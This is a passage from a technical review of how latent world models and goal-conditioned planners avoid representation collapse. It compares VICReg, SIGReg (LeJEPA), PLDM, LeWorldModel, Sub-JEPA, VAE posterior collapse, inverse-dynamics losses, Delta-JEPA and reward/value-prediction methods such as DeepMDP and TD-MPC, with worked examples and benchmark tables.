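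The weight still determines the scale of the embeddings. At $\mu = 1$, the minimum is at $a \approx 0.89$, and only position 4 passes a success threshold of 0.5. At $\mu = 0.1$, the minimum is at $a \approx 0.22$, so a robot at position 2 or 3 would also count as having reached position 4.

On ImageNet, the encoder collapsed without the two penalties. After 100 passes through the data, a linear classifier on its output reached 57.5% accuracy with the variance term alone and 68.6% with both. Training with both for 1,000 passes raised accuracy to 73.2%, close to BYOL's 74.3%. Adding the variance term to BYOL raised its 100-pass accuracy from 69.3% to 70.2%. Bardes and colleagues suggest that BYOL may be collapsing very slowly and that the variance term would stop this.

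Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, relate the VICReg objective to mutual information and derive a bound on how well its embeddings generalise to later tasks. Under their assumptions, this supports using spread as a stand-in for information.

But both penalties can be zero even if almost every state shares its embedding with many others. In $d$ dimensions, $d + 1$ distinct embeddings are enough, such as the corners of a triangle in two dimensions or a tetrahedron in three. An encoder with 192 outputs could therefore sort all observations into 193 groups, and every state in the goal's group would be at distance zero from the goal.

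### SIGReg's test for a Gaussian distribution

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) constrains the whole distribution of embeddings instead of only its variances and covariances. Balestriero and LeCun prove that matching any finite number of moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and variance) does not guarantee that two distributions are the same. In one of their examples, an X-shaped cloud of points has the same covariance matrix as a round Gaussian cloud.

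Their penalty, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian, with mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no dependence between dimensions. Testing this directly in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg tests one direction at a time:

1. Draw $M$ random directions $u$ of length 1 and project each of the $N$ embeddings onto them, which gives numbers $h_n = u^\top z_n$.
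2. For each direction, compute the empirical characteristic function $\hat\varphi(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{ith_n}$, which describes the distribution of the numbers through waves of different frequencies $t$.
3. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, using the Epps–Pulley statistic
$$T = \int w(t)\,\bigl|\hat\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\bigr|^2\,dt,$$
where $w(t)$ gives low frequencies more weight.
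4. Average $T$ over the $M$ directions.

The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies this procedure. It states that two distributions are identical if their projections onto every direction match. So if $T$ were zero in all directions, the embeddings would have the intended Gaussian distribution.

With $w(t) = e^{-t^2/2}$, a constant encoder at the origin has $T \approx 0.41$ in every direction. The square from the table has no VICReg penalty, but projecting it onto either axis gives equal numbers of −1s and 1s, for which $T \approx 0.11$. Sampling noise keeps $T$ above zero in real batches, and even batches of 128 draws from a perfect Gaussian have an average $T$ of about 0.008.

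SIGReg is also practical to optimise. The computation it needs grows linearly with the batch size and the embedding dimension, and the gradient of $T$ with respect to the projected values is bounded, so extreme embeddings do not destabilise training. Drawing new directions at every step covers far more of the space than a single set could. Balestriero and LeCun found that 16 resampled directions can easily outperform thousands of fixed ones. In a test on Gaussian data with hundreds of dimensions, they replaced two coordinates with the X shape, and gradient descent on SIGReg spread those coordinates back into a Gaussian.

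### What the Gaussian guarantees about distances

An exactly Gaussian distribution rules out complete and dimensional collapse, and it limits how many observations can lie near a goal. If the embedding has one dimension, at most 38% of the data can fall within 0.5 of any goal. If it has 192 dimensions, two independent embeddings are about 19.6 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, so almost no pairs would fall within 0.5 of each other by chance. VICReg's two terms impose no comparable limit, as the encoder with 193 groups shows.

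Training only approximates this limit, because the penalty competes with the prediction loss and uses finite batches and a finite number of directions. A batch of 128 embeddings cannot span 192 dimensions, so the distribution can only become full-dimensional across many batches.

Even an exact match to the target distribution does not determine which information the embeddings contain. SIGReg depends only on the set of embeddings, so shuffling them among the observations would leave the penalty unchanged. The prediction loss has to tie the embeddings to the observations, and it favours whatever is predictable. The wallpaper-only encoder, for example, can have zero prediction error and a Gaussian distribution across episodes.

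### The argument that a Gaussian is optimal

Balestriero and LeCun justify the Gaussian both as a safeguard against collapse and as an answer to which distribution of embeddings is best before their uses are known. They answer that question for simple predictors trained on a frozen encoder.

When a linear regression is fitted on embeddings with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along their principal directions, the variance of the fitted coefficients is proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$. For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the $\lambda_k$ are equal. With two dimensions and a total variance of 2, the sum is 2 for an equal split and about 10.5 for a split of 1.9 and 0.1. If the regression also penalises large coefficients, an unequal split increases the bias on any task that depends on the lowest-variance direction.

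This establishes that the variances should be equal, but not that the distribution should be Gaussian. The case for a Gaussian comes from predictors that average the labels of nearby embeddings. Their bias depends on how steeply the density of embeddings changes, because a steep density puts more neighbours on one side of a query than the other. The Fisher information measures this steepness as the average of $\lVert \nabla \log p(z) \rVert^2$ for a density $p$. Among densities with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information.

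The theorems are somewhat weaker than the claim of unique optimality suggests. They assume that the embeddings have a smooth density in all $d$ dimensions and that future queries follow the same distribution as the training data. The nearest-neighbour theorem also requires the unknown target function to have slopes of the same average size in every direction and at every point, and its error term, as printed, is of the same order as the term that the Gaussian minimises. In the kernel theorem, the Gaussian minimises only an upper bound on the bias.

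The regression argument doesn't guarantee a usable goal space. It compares embeddings that contain the same features, so it doesn't address whether the encoder has kept the position of a cup. A trained predictor can give a large coefficient to the direction that encodes the cup's position, but a planner that uses Euclidean distance weights all directions equally. If a scene has only two degrees of freedom, a smooth encoder maps its states to a surface of at most two dimensions, which has no density in a 192-dimensional space.

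The experimental evidence is strong, at least for images. LeJEPA, which combines SIGReg with a prediction loss, trained without a stop-gradient or slow target and reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier. About 50 network architectures trained successfully on a ten-class subset, with accuracies from 91.5% to 95%. The training loss also had a rank correlation of about 85% with classification accuracy, so a designer could use it to choose between models without labels.

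### PLDM and its seven loss terms

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, built a latent world model, PLDM, on penalties derived from VICReg. It learns from recorded images and actions without rewards. Its planner minimises the sum of the distances between the predicted embeddings and the latent goal over the whole plan. Maes and colleagues list seven terms in its training loss:

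- the prediction error
- the variance and covariance terms, computed across the batch at each time step
- the same two terms, computed over time within each trajectory
- the squared distance between consecutive embeddings, which makes trajectories smooth
- the error of an inverse dynamics model

The variance-over-time term directly addresses the wallpaper problem, since an embedding that never changes within a trajectory receives the full penalty. The smoothness term instead favors embeddings that change little between steps, so the relative weights of the two terms matter.

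Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five methods that learn a policy, including contrastive reinforcement learning. In their Two-Rooms task, the agent has to pass through a door and stop within 1.4 pixels of the goal, measured by its true position. With good training data and a fixed layout, PLDM had the lowest success rate, 79.6%, while the others ranged from 86.0% to 100%. When no training trajectory passed through the door, PLDM succeeded in 34.4% of episodes and four of the other methods in 8.4% to 26.3%. The fifth, HILP, which trains latent distances to be proportional to the number of steps between states, succeeded every time.

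PLDM's main strength was generalisation. It was the only method to solve new maze layouts after training on a subset of them, so its goal space was far from collapsed. HILP's results suggest, however, that training distances to match travel time can help more than spreading the embeddings out. HILP also uses a learned policy instead of a planner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the goal space.

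### LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues designed LeWorldModel to avoid having to balance so many terms. Its loss is

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + 0.1 \times \text{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted embedding and SIGReg uses 1,024 random directions. The gradient flows through both sides of the prediction error. The model has about 15 million parameters and 192-dimensional embeddings, and it trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Unlike PLDM's planner, its planner counts only the distance at the end of the plan.

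LeWorldModel is easier to tune than PLDM. Trying $n$ values for each of PLDM's six weights takes $n^6$ runs, whereas a designer can find LeWorldModel's single weight by repeatedly halving an interval. Its two loss terms also fell smoothly during training, while several of PLDM's fluctuated. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model that uses a frozen pretrained encoder, because it represents each image with about 200 times fewer tokens.

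On Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of episodes and PLDM in 78%. Maes and colleagues call this an 18% higher success rate, but the difference is 18 percentage points. Each figure is the average of three training runs, tested on the same 50 trajectories.

The penalty may not account for all of this difference. The PLDM settings that Maes and colleagues selected on Push-T gave zero weight to two of PLDM's seven terms, the inverse dynamics term and the covariance over time. LeWorldModel's score fell to 78% when they trained its predictor without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With another planning algorithm, the gradient-based optimiser Adam, LeWorldModel scored 84% and PLDM 80%.

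LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T peaked near a penalty weight of 0.09 and dropped sharply only at 0.5, where the penalty dominated the prediction loss. An embedding can thus be well spread and still be poor for planning. Performance also dropped when the embedding had fewer than about 184 dimensions.

Maes and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to recover physical quantities from the embeddings. The table gives the correlation between recovered and true values on Push-T and on a task where a robot arm moves a cube.

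| Quantity and probe | PLDM | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T block location, linear | 0.938 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Push-T block angle, linear | 0.745 | 0.902 | 0.979 |
| Push-T block angle, nonlinear | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Cube position, linear | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Cube rotation about the vertical, nonlinear | 0.106 | 0.164 | 0.304 |

On Push-T, LeWorldModel encoded the block's angle, though less linearly than its location. On the cube task, it encoded the cube's position almost perfectly but its rotation hardly at all. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because a cube with identical faces looks the same after a quarter turn. But the result shows that SIGReg can keep embeddings spread out without making them encode every physical variable.

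LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM on Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks. Maes and colleagues suggest that such simple, uniform data make it hard for the encoder to match its embeddings to a 192-dimensional Gaussian, and that trying to do so may leave the latent space less structured. But a linear probe still recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.996, the same as for PLDM, so they attribute the gap to other factors, such as the dynamics model or the planning procedure.

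The latent distance could reconcile these explanations. If the embeddings were exactly isotropic and two directions held the agent's coordinates, those directions would contribute only 2/192, or about 1%, of the average squared distance between independent states. Each of the other 190 directions would have to vary just as much, although the scene contains little else to represent. The planner's cost includes all 192 directions, even though a probe can recover the coordinates from only two. Maes and colleagues did not test this possibility.

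### Sub-JEPA's weaker constraint

*Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie et al., 2026) relaxes the Gaussian constraint to suit tasks with few degrees of freedom. It projects the 192-dimensional embedding onto $K$ subspaces of $192/K$ dimensions and applies SIGReg to each separately. The projections are random, have orthonormal rows and stay fixed throughout training. The penalty no longer tests directions that cut across subspaces, so values in different subspaces may depend on one another.

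Zhao and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel and compared it with Sub-JEPA over six random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent. The figures for PLDM and image-only DINO-WM come from Maes and colleagues.

| Model | Two-Room | Reacher (two-joint arm) | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| DINO-WM | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 |
| LeWorldModel, retrained | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 |
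| Sub-JEPA | 95.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 76.3 |

Sub-JEPA recovered most of the loss on Two-Room and improved on the cube task by 9 points. Its advantage on Reacher was only 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 4 across seeds for both models, so the difference could be noise. The retrained LeWorldModel scored well below the original 96% on Push-T, which narrows its lead over PLDM there from 18 points to about 7.

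The effective rank of the embeddings fell most on Two-Room and the cube task, where planning improved most. Zhao and colleagues say this supports their explanation that the full Gaussian constraint forces the embedding to use too many dimensions. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but it comes from only four tasks.

Too many subspaces can ruin the model. On Push-T, success fell from 89% with 16 subspaces to 28% with 32 and 9% with 64. Zhao and colleagues suggest that normality tests become unreliable in such small subspaces. The constraint itself may also become too weak. With 64 subspaces, each has only three dimensions. If they were at right angles to one another, all could carry rotated copies of the same three numbers and still pass every test, but Push-T has at least five quantities to represent: two coordinates for the agent, two for the block and the block's angle.

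The projections also have to stay fixed. When Zhao and colleagues trained them along with the encoder, success fell from 95% to 62% on Two-Room and from 89% to 57% on Push-T. They attribute the drop to the projections shifting towards directions where the penalty is weaker, so that training reduces the measured penalty without spreading the embeddings as well.

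## What do image reconstruction and action prediction add?

Image reconstruction and action prediction train the encoder to keep information about a target it cannot change, either the camera image or the action the agent took. Variance and distribution penalties spread the embeddings out but do not determine what they encode.

For reconstruction, a decoder $D$ turns each embedding back into an image. For action prediction, an inverse dynamics model $h$ infers the action from the embeddings before and after it. The losses are

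$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(f(o_t)) - o_t \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(f(o_t), f(o_{t+1})) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

If the encoder is constant, $D$ and $h$ always receive the same input, so the best they can do is output the average image and the average action. The losses then equal the total variance of the pixels and of the actions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) points out that any lower action loss requires embeddings that carry information about the action. Action prediction gives no protection against collapse if the actions never vary. For example, if a robot has only ever stepped right, $h$ can predict every action perfectly from a constant embedding.

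Neither loss fixes the scale of the embeddings. In the corridor with $f(x) = ax$, a successful step changes the embedding by $a$ or $-a$, and the inverse model can divide by $a$ to recover the action. This works as well at $a = 0.01$ as at $a = 1$, so the self-predictive loss can still shrink the embeddings until every position falls within the success threshold.

### Imagined goals from a variational autoencoder

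Nair and colleagues used a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each latent dimension, and the decoder receives a random sample from these Gaussians. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an adjustable weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the Gaussians are from ones with mean 0 and variance 1.

The decoder can distinguish two images only if their means differ enough relative to the noise, so the noise sets a scale for latent distance. A plain autoencoder has no such scale, and Nair and colleagues found that distances in its latent space often failed to produce meaningful behaviour.

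They set β to 5, used the mean as the embedding, and trained in this order:

1. An exploration policy collects images, 100 for a reaching task and 10,000 for the others.
2. The β-VAE trains on these images.
3. The program fits a Gaussian to the resulting embeddings.
4. In each episode, it draws a latent goal from this Gaussian, and the policy tries to reach it.
5. For training, it relabels stored transitions with other goals. Half are new draws from the Gaussian and half are later states from the same trajectory.
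6. The β-VAE trains further at intervals while the policy improves.

In simulated reaching and pushing, the agent ended closer to its goals than agents trained with earlier image-based methods. A real robot arm learned to reach from about an hour of experience. In 15 pushing trials, the arm left a puck 4.5 cm from the goal on average, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that used pixel distance.

The researchers measured those distances by hand. They did not know the puck's position during training, so their learning curve for pushing shows the latent-distance reward instead. A collapsed encoder would have produced an even better curve, so only the hand measurements rule out collapse.

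### Posterior collapse

The KL penalty can bring back the constant encoder that reconstruction is supposed to rule out. The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every image. If this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error, training can end with that encoder and a decoder that ignores the code and always outputs the average image. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the encoder's distribution for a given image is called the posterior. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) describes a KL penalty close to zero as a common sign of it.

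The effect on latent goals depends on how the system chooses them:

- If the goal is the mean for a goal image, every embedding and every goal is zero, so the agent has always arrived.
- If the program draws goals from a Gaussian fitted to the embeddings, as Nair and colleagues do, the fitted variance is zero and the agent has again always arrived.
- If it draws goals from the standard Gaussian, the embedding stays at zero and the goal lies about $\sqrt{d}$ away in $d$ dimensions. Nothing the agent does changes that distance, so every goal looks out of reach.

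Posterior collapse can also remove features one at a time. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, solved the case of a linear encoder and decoder. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the images along one of their principal directions, and $\sigma^2$ the noise that the decoder assumes in each pixel. Multiplying the KL term by β has the same effect on the solution as multiplying the noise by β. It follows from their solution that the embedding's variance in the matching dimension is

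$$1 - \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{\lambda} \quad \text{if } \lambda > \beta\sigma^2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, a direction with variance 10 has an embedding variance of 0.9, and one with variance 1.1 has only 0.09. At $\beta = 5$, these embedding variances fall to 0.5 and zero. Features that change few pixels therefore count for less in the latent distance, and they disappear from it when $\beta$ is large enough.

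Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the collapse condition to nonlinear networks. They predict complete collapse when the assumed noise exceeds the largest of these variances. On synthetic data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term reached zero at a noise level of about 1, as predicted.

Lucas and colleagues recommend learning the noise level along with the other weights, because lowering it makes the collapsed solutions unstable. A common alternative is to raise the KL weight gradually from zero to one during training, but they found that the posterior typically collapsed again once the weight reached one.

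### Why reconstruction neglects small objects

Suppose a 64 by 64 pixel image, with values from 0 to 1, shows a puck on a table. The puck covers 41 of the 4,096 pixels, or 1%, and differs from the table by 0.5. It is equally likely to be in any of 100 non-overlapping places. Changes in lighting shift every pixel up or down by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

If the embedding omits the puck's position, the squared reconstruction error rises by about $41 \times 0.5^2 \approx 10$. If it omits the lighting, the error rises by about $4{,}096 \times 0.1^2 \approx 41$, which is four times as much, although the lighting is irrelevant to the task.

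The difference is more extreme in a linear VAE with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. The lighting is a single direction with variance 41, so the embedding keeps almost all of it. The puck's variance of 10 is spread over 99 directions, with about 0.1 in each. This is below the threshold of 1, so the embedding loses the puck completely.

A nonlinear encoder can do better by representing the puck's position compactly. The reconstruction term in the loss is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, and encoding the position reduces it by about 5.1. Distinguishing 100 equally likely places requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so encoding the puck is barely worthwhile at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 5$ the weighted KL term rises to 23, and the best encoder omits the puck but still encodes the lighting. A robot that has never touched the puck would then match a goal image taken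 under the same lights.

*Dreaming* (2020) calls this failure "object vanishing" and gives the same explanation, that the pixel errors of small objects are insignificant compared with those of the rest of the image. *DreamingV2* (2022) adds that such models are sensitive to distractions like shadows and unfamiliar objects.

### Reconstruction in the Dreamer models

Both papers aim to replace the image decoder in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a latent world model and train their policy on imagined trajectories. Dreamer's world model also predicts rewards, and its KL term compares two distributions for the current latent state, one that uses the new image and one predicted from the past alone. The second version of Dreamer introduced separate weights for training the prediction towards the encoder and the encoder towards the prediction, according to *MuDreamer* (2024). With later changes,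 DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft.

DreamerV3, which reconstructs its observations, is still a standard baseline. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares it with two decoder-free versions, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. Pretraining in that work uses no task rewards to shape the world model, so each version depends on its own representation loss.

According to *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), DreamerV3's reconstruction term still encourages the latent state to retain irrelevant detail when images are corrupted. Dreamer agents usually pursue predicted rewards instead of latent goals, so an object missing from the embedding would lower their performance without producing a false success signal.

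### What action prediction keeps and drops

An inverse dynamics model trains the encoder to represent whatever distinguishes one action's effect from another's, mainly the agent's body and the things it moves. The encoder can leave out details such as shadows and wallpaper. Gallouédec and Dellandréa chose this kind of model to learn latent goals for a simulated robot because it gave the best results there. In the experiments described earlier, Schwarzer and colleagues saw no signs of collapse in encoders trained with action prediction, and Bagatella and colleagues' planner did much worse without it.

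The same selectivity can remove information that a goal depends on. If someone else switches a lamp in the corridor on and off at random, the robot's actions are just as easy to infer from an embedding that omits the lamp. The self-predictive loss is also lower without the lamp, because the lamp's next state is unpredictable. The goal "be at position 4 with the lamp on" would then appear reached whenever the robot is at position 4, even if the lamp is off.

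The loss can also fail to capture differences that only show over several steps. Suppose the corridor encoder maps positions 0 and 3 to one corner of a triangle, 1 and 4 to another, and 2 to the third. A step right moves the embedding one corner around the triangle, and a step left moves it one corner back. The inverse model can infer the action even at the end walls, because an embedding that stays at the corner for 0 and 3 always means a blocked step left, and one that stays at the corner for 1 and 4 always means a blocked step right. The action loss is therefore zero, even though position 1 has the same embedding as the goal at position 4.

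Predicting the first of two actions from embeddings two steps apart reveals the fault. From position 1, two attempts to step right lead to position 3, and two attempts to step left lead to position 0. These positions share a corner of the triangle, so the embeddings don't show which way the robot first tried to step. The self-predictive loss also penalises the triangle, but only because of the walls, which a robot in a long corridor would seldom reach.

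Ivashkov and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work contains similar counterexamples. That work proves that multi-step inverse models recover the controllable state in finite environments under strict assumptions, but later research found failures even in that setting, for example when the environment is periodic.

### Sensorimotor World Models

Ivashkov and colleagues tested whether action prediction can prevent collapse on its own. Their model, SMWM, uses the encoder and predictor from LeWorldModel, removes that model's Gaussian penalty and adds a small inverse dynamics network. The loss is the self-predictive loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{inv}}$, and both terms train the encoder.

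In a toy world where actions move a single dot, two directions carried almost all the variance of the 64-dimensional embeddings, and the grid of dot positions appeared in them nearly undistorted. Without the action loss, every position collapsed to the same point. In a version with a second dot that moved at random, the encoder ignored that dot.

They also trained encoders on a triangle that moved and turned, and varied which of these changes the model received as actions. When the model received both, a decoder trained afterwards could redraw the triangle sharply. When it received only the movement, the decoder drew a blur in the right place, because the embedding had lost the orientation. When it received no actions, the embedding collapsed.

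SMWM was compared with the Gaussian penalty on the four tasks used for LeWorldModel, over five training runs and 100 test episodes. SMWM succeeded in 84% of episodes on the cube task, against 59% with the Gaussian penalty, and the two did about equally well on the other three tasks. SMWM also kept its success rate on the cube and two-room tasks when goals were further away.

The comparison may favour SMWM somewhat, because Ivashkov and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each task, from 0.1 for the two-room task to 30 for Push-T, but kept the weight of the Gaussian penalty at 0.09 throughout. The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot, since the best value for the two-room task gave nearly random performance on the two-joint arm.

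On Push-T, SMWM encoded the block's orientation less well than the Gaussian penalty did. A linear probe explained 66% of the variance in orientation with SMWM and 93% with the Gaussian penalty. Nonlinear probes narrowed the gap, explaining 88% and 99%. This is consistent with SMWM's loss, because the action can usually be inferred from the pusher's movement alone. On the cube task, however, SMWM encoded the cube's position slightly better than the Gaussian penalty did.

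The researchers acknowledge that the encoder may discard information that later tasks need, and call this "a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable if goals concern only what the training actions control, but a user who photographs a goal may not know which details the actions control. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses the action loss to divide the latent space into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports better robustness than with the standard loss.

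### Delta-JEPA

Recorded actions often depend on the situation, so an inverse model can sometimes guess them from one image. If a scripted robot always steps right in the left half of the corridor and left in the right half, the model can infer its actions from an encoding that keeps only which half the robot is in. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such shortcuts by giving the action decoder only the difference $f(o_{t+N}) - f(o_t)$, from which it has to infer all $N$ actions in between, with $N = 5$.

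The longer interval also penalises the triangle encoder. In a long corridor, moving five steps right ends six positions away from moving three steps left and then two right, but the encoder gives both sequences the same latent difference.

Zhang and colleagues trained every model three times and tested it on 500 trajectories per task. The table gives success rates in percent. "Both embeddings" is a version of Delta-JEPA whose action decoder receives the two embeddings instead of their difference.

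| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 93.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 | 57.3 |
| LeWorldModel | 74.9 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 64.1 |
| Sub-JEPA | 90.6 | 81.0 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Delta-JEPA, both embeddings | 95.9 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| Delta-JEPA | 100.0 | 81.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 |

Action prediction accounts for most of the improvement on the cube task, since both versions beat the other models by at least 14 points. Using the difference helped mainly on Push-T, where it added 12.6 points. The lead on Reacher is within the variation between runs. The lead over Sub-JEPA on Push-T is also doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues reported 89.0% for Sub-JEPA, their own model, far above the 63.7% in this comparison.

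Without the action loss, the embeddings nearly collapsed and planning on Push-T almost always failed. A weight of 0.1 was still too low. Performance was high and fairly stable over a range of larger weights, peaked at 50, and fell when the weight was too high.

Delta-JEPA also encoded some object properties poorly. On Push-T, the correlation between the block's true location and a linear probe's estimate was 0.93, against 0.98 for LeWorldModel. On the cube task, the correlation was 0.98 for the cube's position but only 0.24 for its rotation about the vertical axis, against 0.74 for PLDM. Delta-JEPA still planned much better than PLDM on this task, probably because the task requires moving the cube to a position. If the goal image differed from the current one only in the cube's rotation, Delta-JEPA's latent distance would be a much less reliable measure of how close the cube was to the goal.

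## Does predicting reward and value keep a decoder-free world model from collapsing?

Reward and value prediction train the encoder to keep what affects the agent's score, whereas action prediction trains it to keep what the agent controls. A decoder-free world model, which does not reconstruct the image, can use small networks to predict the next reward and a state's value from its embedding. If two states share an embedding, each network gives the same output for both, so at least one prediction must be wrong when their rewards or values differ.

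### A four-state example

Suppose a robot starts in a left or a right bay, drives forward into a hall, then drives forward again into a charging dock. It earns a reward of 1 in the dock, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere. Each step of delay multiplies the value by a discount factor of 0.9. States with different letters in the table need different embeddings.

| State | Reward | Value | Code for reward alone | Code for reward and value |
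|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bay | 0 | 0.81 | A | A |
| Right bay | 0 | 0.81 | A | A |
| Hall | 0 | 0.9 | A | B |
| Dock | 1 | 1 | B | C |

Two codes are enough to predict the reward perfectly, and three are enough for both reward and value. Predicting the next embedding also separates the hall from the bays, because otherwise driving forward from code A would sometimes lead to A and sometimes to B. But no loss separates the two bays, since they have the same reward, value and next state. If the goal is a photograph of the robot in the right bay, a robot in the left bay is at distance zero from the goal.

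The losses therefore guarantee only as many codes as there are distinct predictions. If the robot had to turn right to leave the left bay and left to leave the right bay, a network that predicts the value of each action would need a fourth code. If the robot had never reached the dock, every reward and value in its data would be zero, and one code would be enough.

Like action prediction, these losses do not fix the scale of the embeddings, so even the three different codes could all lie within the success threshold.

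### DeepMDP's guarantee and its collapse on Atari

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, turned this argument into a theorem. Their model has two losses, the error in the predicted reward and the distance between the predicted and actual next embeddings. For any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and any action $a$, they prove that

$$|Q(s_1, a) - Q(s_2, a)| \leq K\, \lVert f(s_1) - f(s_2) \rVert + \frac{2\,(L_R + \gamma K L_P)}{1 - \gamma}.$$

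Here $Q$ is the true value of an action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the largest reward and transition errors over all states and actions. The theorem covers policies whose value in the latent model changes by at most $K$ per unit of latent distance. If both errors are zero, two states whose values differ by $\Delta$ must be at least $\Delta/K$ apart in latent space.

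In the example, the values of a bay and the dock differ by 0.19. The theorem keeps their embeddings at least 0.19 apart if $K = 1$, but only 0.0019 apart if $K = 100$. Gelada and colleagues therefore add a penalty that limits how steeply the networks can vary. Even at $K = 1$, a reward error of 0.01 in a single state makes the last term 0.2, so the theorem no longer rules out merging a bay with the dock. A second version of the theorem uses average errors, but its guarantee is useful only for states that the policy visits often.

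Accurate predictions of reward and value rule out harmful merging of states, but training may not produce them. Gelada and colleagues first tested their method in DonutWorld, where an agent earns reward by running clockwise around a ring-shaped track. Early in training, the embeddings tended towards zero in every state, which made the transition loss zero but left the reward loss large. After a few thousand updates, the encoder moved away from this solution and recovered the agent's position.

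On Atari games, an encoder trained on the two losses alone collapsed, mapping every state to a zero embedding. The researchers trained a separate value learner on these embeddings, but its loss did not change the encoder. Raising the batch size from 32 to 100, to include more varied rewards, did not solve the problem. The agent matched a baseline with a fixed random encoder only after the researchers added image reconstruction.

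Rare rewards may explain part of this. If one transition in 100 has a reward of 1 and the rest have none, ignoring reward in the encoder leaves a mean squared reward-prediction error of only about 0.01, so a small reduction in transition loss can outweigh that error. A random batch of 32 transitions would contain no reward 72% of the time, and a batch of 100 would contain none 37% of the time.

Adding the same two losses to C51, a value-learning agent whose own loss also trained the encoder, improved its performance on most of 60 Atari games. When Gelada and colleagues tested the losses separately, the transition loss alone did as well as both together, whereas the reward loss alone made performance drop sharply on Seaquest. C51's value loss probably did more to prevent collapse than predicting the immediate reward did, but Gelada and colleagues did not isolate its effect.

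### MuZero and EfficientZero

MuZero, which plans by searching a tree of possible moves, does not use the transition loss. *MuDreamer* describes MuZero as rolling its latent model forward several steps and predicting the reward, the value and the choice of action at each one. The predicted embeddings do not have to match encodings of later observations, so a constant encoder does not lower the loss by making embeddings easy to predict. Predicting the action can also separate states that have the same value but call for different moves.

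EfficientZero adds to MuZero a consistency loss that matches predicted embeddings to actual ones, with a SimSiam-style stop-gradient. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced the agent, reports that removing this loss made results much worse in every game of the ablation, with 100,000 training steps. Removing only the loss's image augmentation made little difference. MuZero's own losses therefore seem to give the encoder too little to learn from when data are scarce, although poor scores alone do not show that it collapsed.

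This ablation does not measure the contribution of reward and value prediction. Removing either would also disable part of the planner, so a drop in score would be weak evidence about the encoder. A cleaner test would keep the prediction networks but stop their gradients from reaching the encoder.

### TD-MPC and TD-MPC2

TD-MPC, an agent for continuous control, combines reward, value and latent prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives simplified versions of its three losses, whose sum is

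$$\lVert \hat r_t - r_t \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat Q(z_t, a_t) - y_t \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - \operatorname{sg}(z_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where hats mark predictions, $y_t$ is the value target and $\operatorname{sg}$ is a stop-gradient. In its comparison of methods, *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), the paper that introduced TD-MPC, presents latent prediction as an addition to MuZero's reward and value prediction.

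This third loss brings back the incentive to collapse. Ivashkov and colleagues regard TD-MPC's slow target network, rather than its reward prediction, as the main defence against collapse, but this is their interpretation of the design, not an ablation result.

TD-MPC2 also normalises the embedding by dividing the encoder's outputs into groups and applying a softmax within each, so that every group contains positive numbers that sum to 1. *TD-MPC2* (2023) calls this step SimNorm, introduces it to prevent exploding gradients, and describes it as essential to stable training.

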